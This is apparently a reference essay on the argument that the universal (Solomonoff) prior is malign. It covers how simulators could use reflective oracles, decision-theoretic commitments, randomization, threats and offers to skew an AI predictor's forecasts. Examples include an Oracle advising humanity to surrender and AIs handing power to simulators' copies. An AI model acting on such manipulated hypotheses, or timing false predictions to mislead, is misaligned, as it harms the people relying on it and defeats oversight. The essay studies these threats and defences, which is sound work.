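Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one oracle gives consistent answers about all such machines at once. They also show that agents who follow causal decision theory and use the oracle to reason about one another will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some oracle leads the agents to play it. The theory guarantees that the predictions will match the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium they play.

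### Whether a deliberate message could get through

Defenders of Christiano's argument cite reflective oracles as a way for the simulators and their target to model each other without an infinite regress. A sceptical commenter under nostalgebraist's post objects that if a civilization can foresee what the prior predicts about it, it can do the opposite. The oracle will then make the prediction random, and the civilization can send only noise. If the civilization instead prefers to do whatever the oracle predicts, there are many fixed points and no way to tell which one it will get. The commenter concludes that an oracle can be informative only about behaviour that doesn't depend on the oracle's answer.

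The defender replies that fixed points can rule out a great deal even when they don't determine everything. If a civilization has 2^100 possible acts and only two are fixed points, picking one act from the full list takes 100 bits, but picking one of the two takes a single bit. The fixed-point condition supplies the other 99. Players in ordinary games also react to one another, and their equilibria still exclude most of what they could have done. The sceptic grants the point about games but asks for a mathematical model of the whole situation, which neither of them has.

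The 99 bits may not include the one that matters to the simulators. Suppose the act is to write a string of 100 bits, of which the first 99 copy the target's data and the last is the bit that the simulators want the target to predict. Both fixed points could contain the same 99 copied bits and differ only in the last, in which case every bit would get through except the one the scheme was meant to convey.

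But simulators like those in W don't have this problem, because they prefer a prediction of 1 whatever the target expects D to return. D returns 1 whether an oracle predicts that it will or that it won't, so the only fixed point is 1, the bit they want. The sceptic's noise appears when the best bit to write depends on what the other side predicts. In matching pennies, for instance, one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so each has to be unpredictable. A target that tried to outwit the simulators could turn their situation into that game. Rival simulators could also complicate it, if writing the string was worthwhile only when not too many others were working against them.

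### What the formal models establish

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the model the sceptic asked for. It starts from a version of nostalgebraist's problem. An agent that plans with the ordinary universal prior is harder to compute than any of the universes it considers, so its hypotheses don't include any universe that contains such an agent, and it can't give any weight to the universe it is actually in.

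Their solution is a predictor called the reflective universal inductor. It averages over machines that can query an oracle about the inductor's own predictions, giving simpler machines more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent inductor of this kind exists, and that its predictions almost surely become accurate in any universe that one of these machines generates. These universes can contain agents who use the inductor, so such agents can learn to predict one another. An ordinary reflective oracle also makes this possible, but it has to assign some possibly arbitrary output to machines that never halt. The new inductor excludes those machines, as Solomonoff's does, but it limits how often a machine can query the oracle before each bit. Its agents can therefore plan only approximately, and only a limited number of steps ahead.

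So mutual prediction between simulators and an inductor involves no contradiction, and nostalgebraist's objection doesn't show that the scheme is incoherent. But real simulators are worse off than these agents because they have no oracle. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists this among their obstacles, since would-be influencers in different computable universes may find it hard to reason about each other. Wyeth and colleagues report that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approach its answers, but there is never a way to tell how close it has come. The oracle also leads all the agents to expect the same fixed point, whereas simulators and a target who each built their own approximation might settle on different fixed points. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether even their own inductor is unique.

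Eventual accuracy also doesn't rule out a well-timed false prediction. Solomonoff induction limits the total error, measured in bits, to about the length of the shortest program for the true universe. The false prediction in the two-program example, at odds of 1024 to 1, adds ten bits of error. With a camera program of 60 bits, the limit allows six such errors and doesn't determine when they happen. One participant in the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* makes this point about inductors with a time limit, where a hypothesis with goals of its own can choose how long to predict correctly before it misleads anyone.

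### Foresight and the kind of influence

If the target runs W on its hardware, the simulators' choice causes the prediction even if they have no idea what the prediction is for. The same was true of simulators who didn't know their output channel. But if the 8 and the 3 are wild guesses, the simulators will harm their own interests about as often as they help them, and they have no reason to put resources into the scheme. The lag makes the effect harder to foresee for exactly the targets that best fit the causal view. If a target waits for W to finish, the simulators can't watch it to the end, so they have to rely on inference.

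On the logical view, M depends on what D returns whether or not anybody can foresee the result. But this dependence counts as control only because D's answer depends on what the answer would bring about, which is true only as far as D's estimates follow the facts about the target. If they don't, the simulators still determine part of M but hardly control it. They would have the most power of this kind with a target that could compute M exactly, but they could never simulate such a target.

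The acausal view requires the target to predict what the simulators will write, and the simulators to predict how the target will respond. If the only fixed point is a coin toss, the target can do no better than assign their bit a probability of 1/2, and the simulators' wishes have no effect on that probability. If there are several fixed points, the target's prediction may match the simulators' decision perfectly, but whatever selects the fixed point explains the match, and it need not be the simulators' wishes. Simulators who want the same bit whatever the target predicts avoid both problems. A target that models them accurately enough to capture this preference can predict their bit without an oracle.

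## What each decision theory tells the simulators to do

Suppose the simulators have overcome these difficulties and can foresee what the target will do with each possible prediction. They care about what happens in the target's universe, but writing the right string takes matter and energy that they could use in their own. Whether they should write it depends on their decision theory and on how much of their program the target runs.

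| | Target runs the whole program | Target simulates the early history | Target only reasons about the simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Write, if the chance of being in such a run justifies the cost | Commit, on the same condition, but later break the promise if possible | Don't write |
| EDT | Write, if that is good enough news about what all the copies do | Commit, and keep the promise if keeping it is evidence of what the target expected | Write, if that is good enough evidence of what the target concludes |
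| FDT and UDT | Write, if the gain from all the runs exceeds the cost to all the copies | Commit and keep the promise, on the same condition | Write, if the target's conclusion depends closely enough on the simulators' decision procedure |

### Causal decision theory and the chance of being in a run

The simulators cause the prediction only if the target's hardware is running them. They can't tell whether it is or whether they live in an identical universe that nobody computes, so a CDT agent has to multiply the gain by the probability that the hardware is running her.

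The same reasoning supports taking only box B, rather than both boxes, in Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates the chooser. This exception goes back to the 1980s. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, mentions writing a paper on it twenty years earlier that the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the average gain for a chooser who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking only B is worth $1,000,000 more if she is the simulation and $1,000 less if she is real, an average gain of $499,500.

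In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the predictor must run such a simulation. A person could base her choice on anything, even the number of letters in her first teacher's name, so a reliable predictor would need to know everything about her. A student objected that people can often be predicted from limited data. Aaronson agreed, and described a simple program he had written that correctly guessed which of two keys people would press next about 70% of the time. A person has no reason to wonder whether she is inside a program like that. Against such a predictor, CDT again recommends taking both boxes, just as it recommends not writing when the target only reasons.

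*Outside the Box*, an article from the physics research organization FQXi, reports that the physicist Patrick Hayden has considered a quantum computer that learns the result of a simulation without creating a copy of the chooser's mind. The chooser would then know that she was real, so a CDT agent would take both boxes. A target removes the simulators' causal reason in the same way if it replaces their decision with a constant before running their program.

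None of this requires a choice to affect the past. A commenter under the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that it did, and the poster replied with a timeline: the simulated agent chooses, the predictor fills or empties the box, and then the real agent chooses. In the same discussion, Neal described the two agents as different people making separate decisions. He compared the chooser's uncertainty about which agent they are to that of a woman who knows from family stories that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

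A simulated chooser never gets to spend the money, so the argument also requires her to care about someone else. In the 2006 paper, Neal supposes that she sympathizes with the real chooser or always meant to give the money to charity. Neal's more recent paper adds that the simulation will end whatever she chooses, and that refusing to help would require an ethics in which "me" matters separately from people who closely resemble me. The simulators are more like the chooser who gives to charity, because they want a particular outcome in the target's world and don't care which copy brings it about. A civilization that cared only about its own universe would gain nothing from the prediction under any of the theories.

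If the target simulates only the early history, the causal reason applies to the founders but not to their descendants. A CDT agent among the descendants won't spend resources on the scheme unless the founders have left her no choice.

### Evidential and functional decision theory

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a later essay by Aaronson, describes the chooser and her simulation as two entities "tethered together" with common interests. EDT and FDT agents reason roughly in this way. When an EDT agent learns that she will write the string, she also learns that every copy of her will, so she compares the gain from all the runs with the loss to all the copies. An FDT agent makes the same comparison because one decision procedure determines what all the copies do, and neither agent needs to know which copy she is.

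EDT and FDT can still recommend different things. Suppose civilizations in simpler universes are more inclined to attempt the scheme. Writing the string would then be evidence that one's own universe is simple and has a lot of weight in the prior, which is good news for anyone hoping to influence the target. An EDT agent might count this evidence as a reason to write, just as she might avoid smoking in the smoking lesion problem, unless she already knew how strongly inclined she was to attempt the scheme. An FDT agent would ignore it, because writing doesn't make the universe any simpler.

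When the target has simulated only the founders, an EDT agent may act differently as a descendant than as the man stranded in the desert. Once the man reaches the city, he knows that the driver picked him up, so paying gives him no further evidence of a good outcome and he keeps the money. The descendants never see what the target predicted, so an EDT agent among them will keep the promise if doing so is evidence that the target expected them to. If they learned the prediction, she would stop keeping the promise, but a UDT agent would continue, just as she still takes only one box when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

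EDT and FDT can also recommend writing when the target only reasons about the simulators. An EDT agent needs only a correlation between her choice and the target's conclusion. In *notes on can you control the past*, Nate Soares distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm and says that a predictor who reasons accurately about what the algorithm returns thereby instantiates it in the relevant sense, even without simulating the rest of the person. An FDT agent can therefore treat the target's reasoning as another place where her algorithm operates, although nobody has a full theory of what else would change if the algorithm returned something different.

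Even a weak correlation can matter. If the target's probability for 1 is only one percentage point higher when the simulators write than when they don't, they get 1% of what they would gain by moving it from 0% to 100%. That may be enough if the decision is important and writing takes few resources.

### Comparing the totals

CDT and FDT agents often make the same decision for different reasons. The following derivation is this reference's own. Suppose r copies of the simulators are in runs on targets' machines and b copies are outside any run. The simulators gain G from each run in which they write the string, and every copy loses c by writing it.

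An FDT agent adds up everything that follows from her procedure returning "write". The total gain is rG and the total cost is (r + b)c, so she writes if

rG > (r + b)c.

A CDT agent considers only her own copy. If she thinks she is equally likely to be any of them, the probability that she is in a run is r/(r + b), so she writes if

rG/(r + b) > c.

The second condition is the first divided by the number of copies, so the two are equivalent. Suppose one copy is in a run, 999 are outside, and writing reduces utility by 1.

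| Gain per successful run | FDT: total for all copies | CDT: expected value for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2000 − 1000 = +1000 | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| 500 | 500 − 1000 = −500 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

Both agents write when the gain is 2000 and refuse when it is 500. So simulators who reject logical control altogether may still have a reason to act, even if they are almost certain that nobody is running them. It is enough that they think the gain from a successful run would be more than a thousand times what one copy gives up by writing.

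If the target stops before copies in a simulated early history incur c, the FDT total becomes rG − bc. The CDT value is again this total divided by r + b, so the two agents still agree.

The derivation is a simple case of a theorem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. Cooper and colleagues restate it for problems where an agent's choice is linked to other parts of the world only through exact copies of her. Under the theorem, if a plan would be best to adopt in advance, a CDT agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate, provided she divides her credence among the copies in the right way. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later showed that the plans such an agent has no reason to leave are exactly those whose expected value doesn't initially rise as she shifts probability towards any other act.

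### When nobody runs the simulators

If r is zero, the CDT agent expects a loss from writing and no gain. The FDT formula also gives a loss, but it leaves out targets that only reason. Suppose one such target will predict whatever D returns, a prediction of 1 is worth 2000, and 1000 copies outside any run would each lose 1 by writing. An FDT agent expects a net gain of 1000, while a CDT agent expects to lose 1. The two theories disagree about the simulators most clearly in this case.

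Cooper and colleagues consider a way to remove it. Perhaps an agent should treat a prediction that will match what she does as a copy of herself, and give some credence to being it, even if nobody simulates her. In their most general proposal, an agent's credence in being some part of the world depends partly on how fast that part's behaviour changes as her policy changes. The simulators could therefore give substantial credence to being a target that follows their reasoning closely, and none to being one that uses a rule with no reference to them. CDT could then recommend writing even when the target only reasons.

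These credences are hard to accept as beliefs about where one is. Simulators certain that nobody was running them would still have to think it quite likely that they were part of somebody's argument. Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the proposal's conditions, and Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. Such beliefs are a useful way to represent the dependence, but they give a CDT agent no independent reason to think she might be the target's prediction.

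### How to divide credence among copies

The derivation gave every copy the same credence. That is uncontroversial if the simulators know how many copies there are, but people disagree about how to assign credence when the number is uncertain. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug between the two wakings that erases her memory of the first. Halfers say she should still give heads a probability of 1/2 on waking, since she always knew she would wake up. Thirders say she should give it 1/3, because a third of the wakings in repeated trials follow heads.

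Neal defends thirding by adding a prince whom the researchers wake on both days, whether the coin lands heads or tails. When he finds Beauty awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because she is certain to be awake after tails but has only a 1/2 chance of being awake on a given day after heads. Beauty has the same information as the prince, so Neal sees no reason for her to disagree.

The founders of a civilization could be in a similar position. In another invented example, a target exists only if a coin lands tails. Either way, the founders live in a universe that nobody computes, but after tails the target also simulates their early history in nine different programs. Committing to the scheme lowers the payoff of the people outside the simulations by 10 and doesn't lower that of the simulated founders. Each simulation in which the founders commit adds 2 to their payoff in one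 version of the example and 3 in the other.

| How the founders reason | Gain of 2 per simulation | Gain of 3 per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| UDT, choosing a plan before the toss | −1, refuse | +3.5, commit |
| CDT with thirding | −0.2, refuse | +0.6, commit |
| CDT with halfing | −4.6, refuse | −4.2, refuse |
| EDT with thirding | +6.4, commit | +14.5, commit |
| EDT with halfing | −1, refuse | +3.5, commit |

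After heads, the plan loses 10, and after tails, it yields the gain from nine simulations minus 10. Its value before the toss is the average of these two outcomes. A CDT thirder spreads her credence evenly over eleven possible positions, nine of which are in a simulation, and makes the same decisions as the UDT agent. A CDT halfer assigns only 45% credence to being in a simulation and turns down a plan she would have wanted to adopt in advance.

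The EDT thirder makes the mistake of counting the copies twice. She gives tails a probability of 10/11 because there are ten copies after tails and only one after heads. She then also credits her choice with the gain from all nine simulations, because the copies decide alike. A CDT thirder uses the number of copies only in her credences, and an EDT halfer uses it only in her gains.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows the same mistake in a Sleeping Beauty game. Choosing Left pays 5 after heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each of the two wakings after tails. Before the toss, Left is worth 2.5 on average and Right 2. But an EDT thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she chooses Right.

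Rachael Briggs has argued that causal decision theorists should favour thirding and evidential decision theorists halfing. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a pair of bets that Briggs used in 2010 to show that an EDT agent who updates like a thirder can be led into a sure loss. On Sunday the agent accepts a bet that wins about $15 on heads and loses about $15 on tails. At each waking she accepts a second bet that loses about $20 on heads and wins about $5 on tails, because she expects to win it twice after tails. Each bet looks attractive because its stakes are a few cents in her favour, but together the bets lose her about $5 however the coin lands.

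Halfing doesn't always protect an EDT agent. The 2017 paper also describes a game with a coin that can land on its edge, where an EDT halfer earns 4/3 on average when she could have earned 2. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halfing pick out the same stable strategies in games where a player never unknowingly faces the same decision twice. The simulators aren't in such a game, because the same decision comes up in many programs. Updateless agents avoid the problem because they choose a plan before updating on anything.

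### Gains that don't add up

The derivation also assumed that each run brings the same gain whatever happens in the others. Suppose instead that the target runs two copies, and that the simulators gain 10 if at least one copy writes but lose 3 for each copy that does. If both write, the total is 10 − 6 = 4. A CDT agent who expects the other copy to write will refuse, to avoid losing 3, and one who expects it to refuse will write. So neither writing for certain nor refusing for certain is a stable plan for her.

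She can settle on writing with probability 0.7. The other copy then fails to write 30% of the time, so her writing adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, the same amount she loses by writing. The expected total is 4.9, the most that two copies following the same plan can get if they randomize separately. In this case the theorem leads a CDT agent to the best plan.

The result is less reassuring if both copies must write to succeed. Writing for certain is best, with a total of 4, and a CDT agent will write if she expects the other copy to write. But she will also keep refusing if she expects it to refuse, since writing alone would lose her 3. Writing with a probability of 0.3 is also stable, although its expected total of −0.9 is the worst available. Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a story about two bank robbers, one of whom partly mirrors the other's choice. A CDT agent in that story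 can settle on cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 (the best option), about 0.36 (the worst) or zero. Simulators who follow CDT may therefore settle on the best plan or on a worse one, whereas FDT agents compare whole plans and choose the best.

The theorem also requires the copies to randomize independently. Copies in programs with different random bits can do this, but if the target runs exactly the same program twice, both copies get the same result. When one success is enough, these identical copies do best by always writing, but a CDT agent would abandon that plan in the hope that the other copy would write instead. Cooper and colleagues show that the independence requirement can't be dropped in general.

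They also prove that if a small change in policy can cause a sudden jump elsewhere, no reasonable way of assigning credence to being in different places always reconciles CDT with the best plan. A target's response would jump in this way if it trusted only commitments that were certain to be kept and ignored one with a 99.99% chance of being kept.

### Acting only some of the time

Christiano's suggestion that the simulators act with only some probability can save them most of the effort. If they outweigh the camera program 1000 to 1 when every version of their universe acts, then when only a fraction p of the versions act, the odds are 1000p to 1 and the target's probability for the simulators' bit is 1000p/(1000p + 1).

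| Versions that act | Target's probability for their bit | Average cost, if acting costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.9% | 100 |
| Half | 99.8% | 50 |
| One in 10 | 99.0% | 10 |
| One in 100 | 90.9% | 1 |
| One in 1000 | 50% | 0.1 |

As p, the share of versions that act, is reduced, the simulators' average loss falls in proportion, but the probability that the target gives their bit hardly falls at first. Suppose that a prediction of their bit with probability 1 is worth 40 to the simulators, and that a less confident prediction is worth proportionally less. If all versions act, they gain about 40 and lose 100, so the scheme isn't worthwhile. If 1.9% of them act, the target still gives their bit a probability of 95%, so they gain 38 and lose an average of 1.9. Randomization therefore makes the scheme well worthwhile for simulators who would give it up if they could only act in every version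 or in none.

Cohen illustrates his objection to randomizing with a pair of shoes. Someone who won't pay $100 for them could buy them with 1% probability, but then she would get them only 1% of the time. The simulators differ because a version of them that does nothing benefits from the target's belief as much as one that acts.

The plan may need a commitment before the toss, because people in a version where the toss selects them to act face the full loss of 100 for a gain of 38. An EDT agent who updates on the result will refuse, even though she would have approved of the plan beforehand. If everyone in her position reasons this way, nobody acts and the target's probability for their bit is zero. A UDT agent needs no commitment, because she still judges the plan by its average loss of 1.9.

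A CDT agent also needs the commitment because after the toss she can affect only her own version's output, which may make up a small part of the total weight. Before the toss, all the versions share one early history. If the target simulates that history to estimate what they will do, the founders' decision in the simulation changes its estimate for every version. So causal decision theorists would have to commit their descendants to following the result of the toss while the target might still be simulating their early history.

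Acting rarely also works less well when there are rivals. If a second group of simulators wants the opposite bit and has the same weight, each side gets about half of the target's credence. If one side then halves its share of acting versions, its credence falls from about 50% to 33%. Christiano mentions this exception and thinks rival groups might bargain early in their histories to avoid wasting resources on the contest.

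The same arithmetic applies to disagreement about decision theory. Suppose the 1000-to-1 advantage assumes that every civilization with weight in the prior takes part, but only one in fifty, counted by weight, follows a theory that recommends it. The odds are still 20 to 1 in the simulators' favour, so the target is 95% confident of their bit. Cohen's point estimates imply a much smaller share, about one in a million, which Christiano finds surprisingly low but not indefensible. At that share, the odds are 1000 to 1 in favour of the camera program. So the simulators could influence the target even if most civilizations rejected the theories that recommend trying, as long as those that tried weren't too rare.

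## Whether the target's way of deciding removes the influence

The calculations in the last section assumed that the simulators gain something from each prediction they shift. They gain nothing if the target would have done the same thing anyway. In that case, D assigns both predictions the same value, and writing the string only leaves the simulators worse off. So a target might be able to protect itself by changing how it decides, without repairing its inductor.

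### Refusing to be moved

Two commenters under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagree about whether the target's way of deciding can remove the influence. The first thinks malign priors are much more a problem of decision theory than of belief. On this view, the simulators will try to influence the target only if it would respond. A target with a logical decision theory, such as FDT or UDT, can therefore adopt a policy of not responding, which leaves the simulators with no reason to try. The commenter accepts that malign priors might be a real problem for targets that follow CDT or EDT.

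The second commenter replies that the target needs a model of its situation before it can apply a decision theory, and that this model comes from its prior, which the simulators have shifted. The result looks to the target like the way the world is, not like manipulation. Even a suspicion that its beliefs had been manipulated against it would come from the same prior.

The first commenter then sketches a more formal version. The target compares the hypothesis that its observations come from the real world with the hypothesis that simulators in a simpler universe have copied them to influence it. The second hypothesis is probable only if the simulators would bother, which depends on the target's policy. The hypothesis is likely if the target supposes it would heed them, and unlikely if it supposes it wouldn't. Similarly, an agent with a logical decision theory thinks it very unlikely that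 Newcomb's predictor expects her to take both boxes.

On this proposal, the target's policy helps determine which beliefs are correct, rather than overruling the target's beliefs. In the two-program example, simulators who expected a refusal would never copy the camera's record, so their 50-bit program would not match the data and only the camera program would remain.

The second commenter still doesn't see how an agent could ignore the simulation when it has to trust its own world model. He gives an example with no visible simulators. An agent is going about its daily life when its world model, a black box, starts to predict that most available actions will lead to an enormous loss.

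### False forecasts, offers and threats

The two commenters are partly talking about different attacks. Suppose an inductor assigns 99.9% probability to a dam failing tonight, and the target evacuates the valley, as the simulators wanted. The target is trying to save people from a flood it expects, not responding to the simulators, and every decision theory would recommend evacuating. To refuse, the target would have to know that the 99.9% came from programs with simulators in them, which it can't tell from the number alone. It could ignore all the inductor's predictions, but that would make the inductor useless to it.

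An offer is different because the target must know about the simulators to respond. Suppose the target believes that simulators have made copies of it and will reward or punish those copies depending on whether they obey. Suppose also that its prior gives the copies 1000 times as much weight as the original. The original loses 100 by obeying, the copies lose nothing, and the reward or punishment is worth 1 to a copy. The table gives the value of each policy to a UDT target, which adds up the weighted results.

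| What the simulators do | Policy of obeying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward obedience, and make copies only if the target would obey | 1000 − 100 = +900 | 0 |
| Punish refusal, but make copies only if the target would obey | −100 | 0 |
| Punish refusal, and make copies whatever the target's policy is | −100 | −1000 |

The UDT target refuses in the second row, and simulators who foresee this won't make the threat. A CDT target gives in because it takes the copies' existence as settled and thinks it is almost certainly one of them, so it expects to lose about 0.1 by obeying and about 1 by refusing. A logical decision theory therefore protects the target against threats from simulators who adjust to its policy.

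But the same UDT target accepts the reward in the first row, which is a good deal by its own weights. If the weight of 1000 is a mistake, the target has given up 100 for something worth much less. Another commenter under the post makes this point about priors in general. Simulators can exploit either kind of target if its prior is bad, because a CDT target then assigns too much probability to the simulations and a UDT target assigns too much value to the offer.

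Deterrence also has to be nearly complete. Suppose that 99% of the simulators, by weight, give up on a target that refuses, and that the other 1% are machines that some earlier generation built to write the string regardless. If all the simulators together outweigh the camera program 1000 to 1, the remaining 1% still outweigh it 10 to 1, which keeps the target 91% confident of the false bit.

### What a causal decision theorist would do

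The commenter who compared the two kinds of target also disagreed with Wyeth about whether CDT agents make acausal trades. That disagreement is about wording, since both agree that a CDT agent will obey if it thinks it is probably in a simulation that rewards obedience. They also disagree substantively about whether the agent would come to believe this and whether it would keep believing it.

Wyeth argues that running a trillion simulations of someone doesn't multiply the simulators' prior weight by a trillion. Under the universal prior, a program has to specify which copy's observations it prints. Picking out one of 10^12 copies typically takes about 40 bits, which divides that program's weight by roughly 10^12 and cancels the gain from running so many copies. The commenter concedes that the simulators' universe needn't have much weight, but thinks some universe probably will have much weight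 if the prior is wrong by a few orders of magnitude. The simulators would then come from whichever universes the prior overrates.

Wyeth also expects experience to correct a mistaken prior. The commenter answers that it can't while the simulation and the real world look the same, because observations that both hypotheses predict equally well leave their odds unchanged. Wyeth replies that learning starts as soon as the two differ, for instance when a promised reward fails to arrive. The commenter responds that it may be too late by then, because the simulators may have asked for something irreversible, such as handing over all power to a copy of them.

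Wyeth notes that threats are harder to disprove than promises. A target that always obeys never finds out whether the simulators would have punished it. So experience protects a CDT target best when the simulators need a long series of small favours, and hardly at all when they need a single large favour.

### Weighting situations by their stakes

David Matolcsi thinks the trouble starts when people ask a predictor for probabilities. In his *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, an Oracle advises humanity to surrender to its alien neighbours. The Oracle is right about its own situation, since most beings like it are in simulations, and it honestly reports what it expects to observe.

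Matolcsi finds two faults in the arrangement. The first is that the Oracle and the humans have different evidence about where they are. For example, a farmer learns that aliens are about to take over his planet, and he objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle has heard only one sentence from him, and it agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed beyond that sentence.

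The second fault, which Matolcsi considers the more serious, is that the humans asked how likely the president was to approve, when what mattered was how much good each choice would do. In the real world, large parts of a universe depend on the war. In a cheap simulation, almost nothing does. Suppose the Oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, where surrendering is better by 1, while in the real world surrendering is worse by 1,000,000. The expected value of surrendering is then

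0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −999.

A chooser who weights each situation by its stakes goes to war, even though she shares the Oracle's belief about where she probably is. To change her decision, the simulators would have to make the simulated choice matter more, and adding copies that take little compute doesn't do that efficiently.

Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing the post, he thought he was probably in a short simulation that would end when he finished, perhaps with a thank-you message in the sky. But he wouldn't bet a friend $100 on seeing the message, because if he won, the simulation would be about to end and the money would be worthless.

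The method also works against the false forecast about the dam. Programs in which simulators invent the flood mostly describe situations where there is no real valley to evacuate, so a chooser who cares about real valleys gives them little weight in the decision. One commenter on Matolcsi's post proposes building this into the Oracle by making it indifferent to how well it performs in simulations. In either case, someone has to examine the hypotheses and judge what the choice affects in each, which a user who receives only the figure of 99.9% can't do.

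Another commenter objects that the target can't know what its simulators want and so has no reason to favour one action over another. Matolcsi replies that all possible simulators share at least one interest, which is for the target to hand power to an AI that estimates the distribution of simulators' values and then serves those values.

Simulators could also make the target a large offer, either by giving it a big simulated world to influence or by promising it resources in their own universe. If they promised something worth 10,000 in the example above, surrendering would have an expected value of 0.999 × 10,000 − 1000 = 8990. Matolcsi calls this a fair deal rather than hacking, and thinks the target should let it influence the decision.

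But the deal is fair only if the 99.9% is correct. If the correct probability were 50%, the same surrender would lose an expected 495,000. One of his readers points out that calculating an expected value still requires a prior over worlds, and calls that the cursed part. Whatever her prior, weighing the stakes protects a chooser from simulations that take few resources to run. But if her prior gives the simulators' universe too much weight, she can still be swayed by promises that would take them many resources to keep, which is how the UDT target lost 100 in the first row of the table.

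### Doing without a fixed prior

Matolcsi returned to the problem in a 2026 sequence of posts. In the first, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he considers defining a probability as the one Solomonoff induction would assign, and gives malignity as one reason not to. He argues that even a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilization uses a billionth of its resources to simulate minds in a period like ours would make the simulated minds vastly outweigh the real ones. The all-things-considered probability of rain tomorrow would then depend mostly on what kind of simulation we might be in.

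He also tries defining probabilities by bets, and finds that the answers depend on the bettor's values. His example uses Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. At each waking, she can choose to get a chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to get one if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her probability of heads is the p at which she doesn't mind which she gets. If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, p is 1/3. If eating the same chocolate twice is no better than eating it once, p has to satisfy

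½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²) = ½,

which gives about 0.382. So Beauty's "probability" changes with her opinion about repeated experiences. Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are useful for ordinary questions, where he silently assumes that he isn't in a simulation. For questions about simulations, he wants to know which bet or action is at issue.

Several readers think this proves too much. One says that a strange result might only show that the naive idea of probability was wrong. Another denies that people who estimate probabilities are guessing what a Solomonoff inductor would assign. Someone who doubts that Bigfoot is in the next room, for example, has an opinion about the room rather than about the inductor. This second objection seems right, and it means a target can keep ordinary probabilities while giving up the universal prior as the standard for them.

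The last post in the sequence, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, replaces the prior with weights that express how much Matolcsi cares about different kinds of world. The value he can get from each kind is capped at its weight. If he gives worlds run by a certain sort of simulator a weight of 1%, no promise from those simulators can add more than 1% of everything he could achieve, however large the reward. He treats religion the same way. A world with a weight of 1 in 20,000 can't outweigh all the others, even if the reward in it is infinite.

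Matolcsi also refuses to write the weights down as a formula, because he thinks people could game any formal definition. For example, a civilization might build the biggest obelisk in its universe to make its location easier to describe, and so give itself more weight. He would decline to care about that.

A target like this would be much harder to exploit than one that maximizes expected value under the universal prior. Its weights are judgements, so simulators would have to predict its considered opinions rather than just work out which Turing machine it uses. But Matolcsi gets this protection by choosing the weights himself, so his proposal wouldn't help somebody who had already committed to acting on a Solomonoff inductor's output.

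### Kosoy's diagnosis

Xu's post on the malign prior suggests that the Solomonoff prior's odd notion of simplicity is part of the problem. Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in her review of the post. She thinks the attack would work against any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, can work out which civilizations are likely to exist and what they want, and is what she calls cartesian. A cartesian agent's hypotheses are directly about its own observations and actions, rather than about a world in which it is one object among many.

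Such an agent needs every hypothesis to include a bridge rule, which maps the state of a universe to what the agent sees. In the two-program example, suppose the camera program uses 30 of its 60 bits for physics and 30 for finding the camera. The simulators' program might use 40 bits for physics and only 10 for its output channel, because the simulators have put the data somewhere easy to read. Their physics is more complicated, but their program is ten bits shorter overall. Its advantage comes from the shorter bridge rule, so a better measure of the simplicity of physics wouldn't stop the simulators. Kosoy expects the same attack to threaten neural networks and priors that favour fast programs.

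This explains why the Holy One in her story believes in the simulators when a milkmaid in the same world wouldn't. The simulation hypothesis explains well why someone would find herself at the centre of events, but it explains that world's laws poorly, so only a reasoner who asks why she is herself has much reason to accept it. Matolcsi's farmer and Oracle disagree for a similar reason.

One reader of the review doubts that any argument about distant civilizations could persuade him to stab his family, and suggests an AI that stops and asks for guidance when its motives conflict. Kosoy answers that an AI that stopped at every tiny conflict would never do anything. One that ignored small conflicts, Kosoy argues, would accept the simulators' hypothesis, because a cartesian agent considers it astronomically more probable than the truth and would give the objections almost no weight.

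Kosoy thinks a robust defence probably has to get rid of cartesianism. It might not be enough for the agent to learn from experience to think of itself as part of the physical world. The agent could do this by adopting a hypothesis that is a reasoner with that view of itself, but this inner reasoner would have its own goal, something like making itself look probable. The agent would then have escaped the simulators but would be relying on another mind with the wrong values. Kosoy says these ideas aren't fully worked out yet.

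Schwarz considers a different change to the target's beliefs. He thinks rationality requires giving negligible credence to scenarios in which one's experiences are radically deceptive, and many simulation scenarios seem to be like that. He admits that the argument is a little too quick, since David Chalmers has argued that people in a simulation could still be right about their tables and trees. The requirement would be easier to apply to simulators who feed a target false data at a crucial moment, because that is deception on any view. But under the universal prior, a program's weight depends only on its length, so programs that produce deceptive experiences get no lower weight for doing so.

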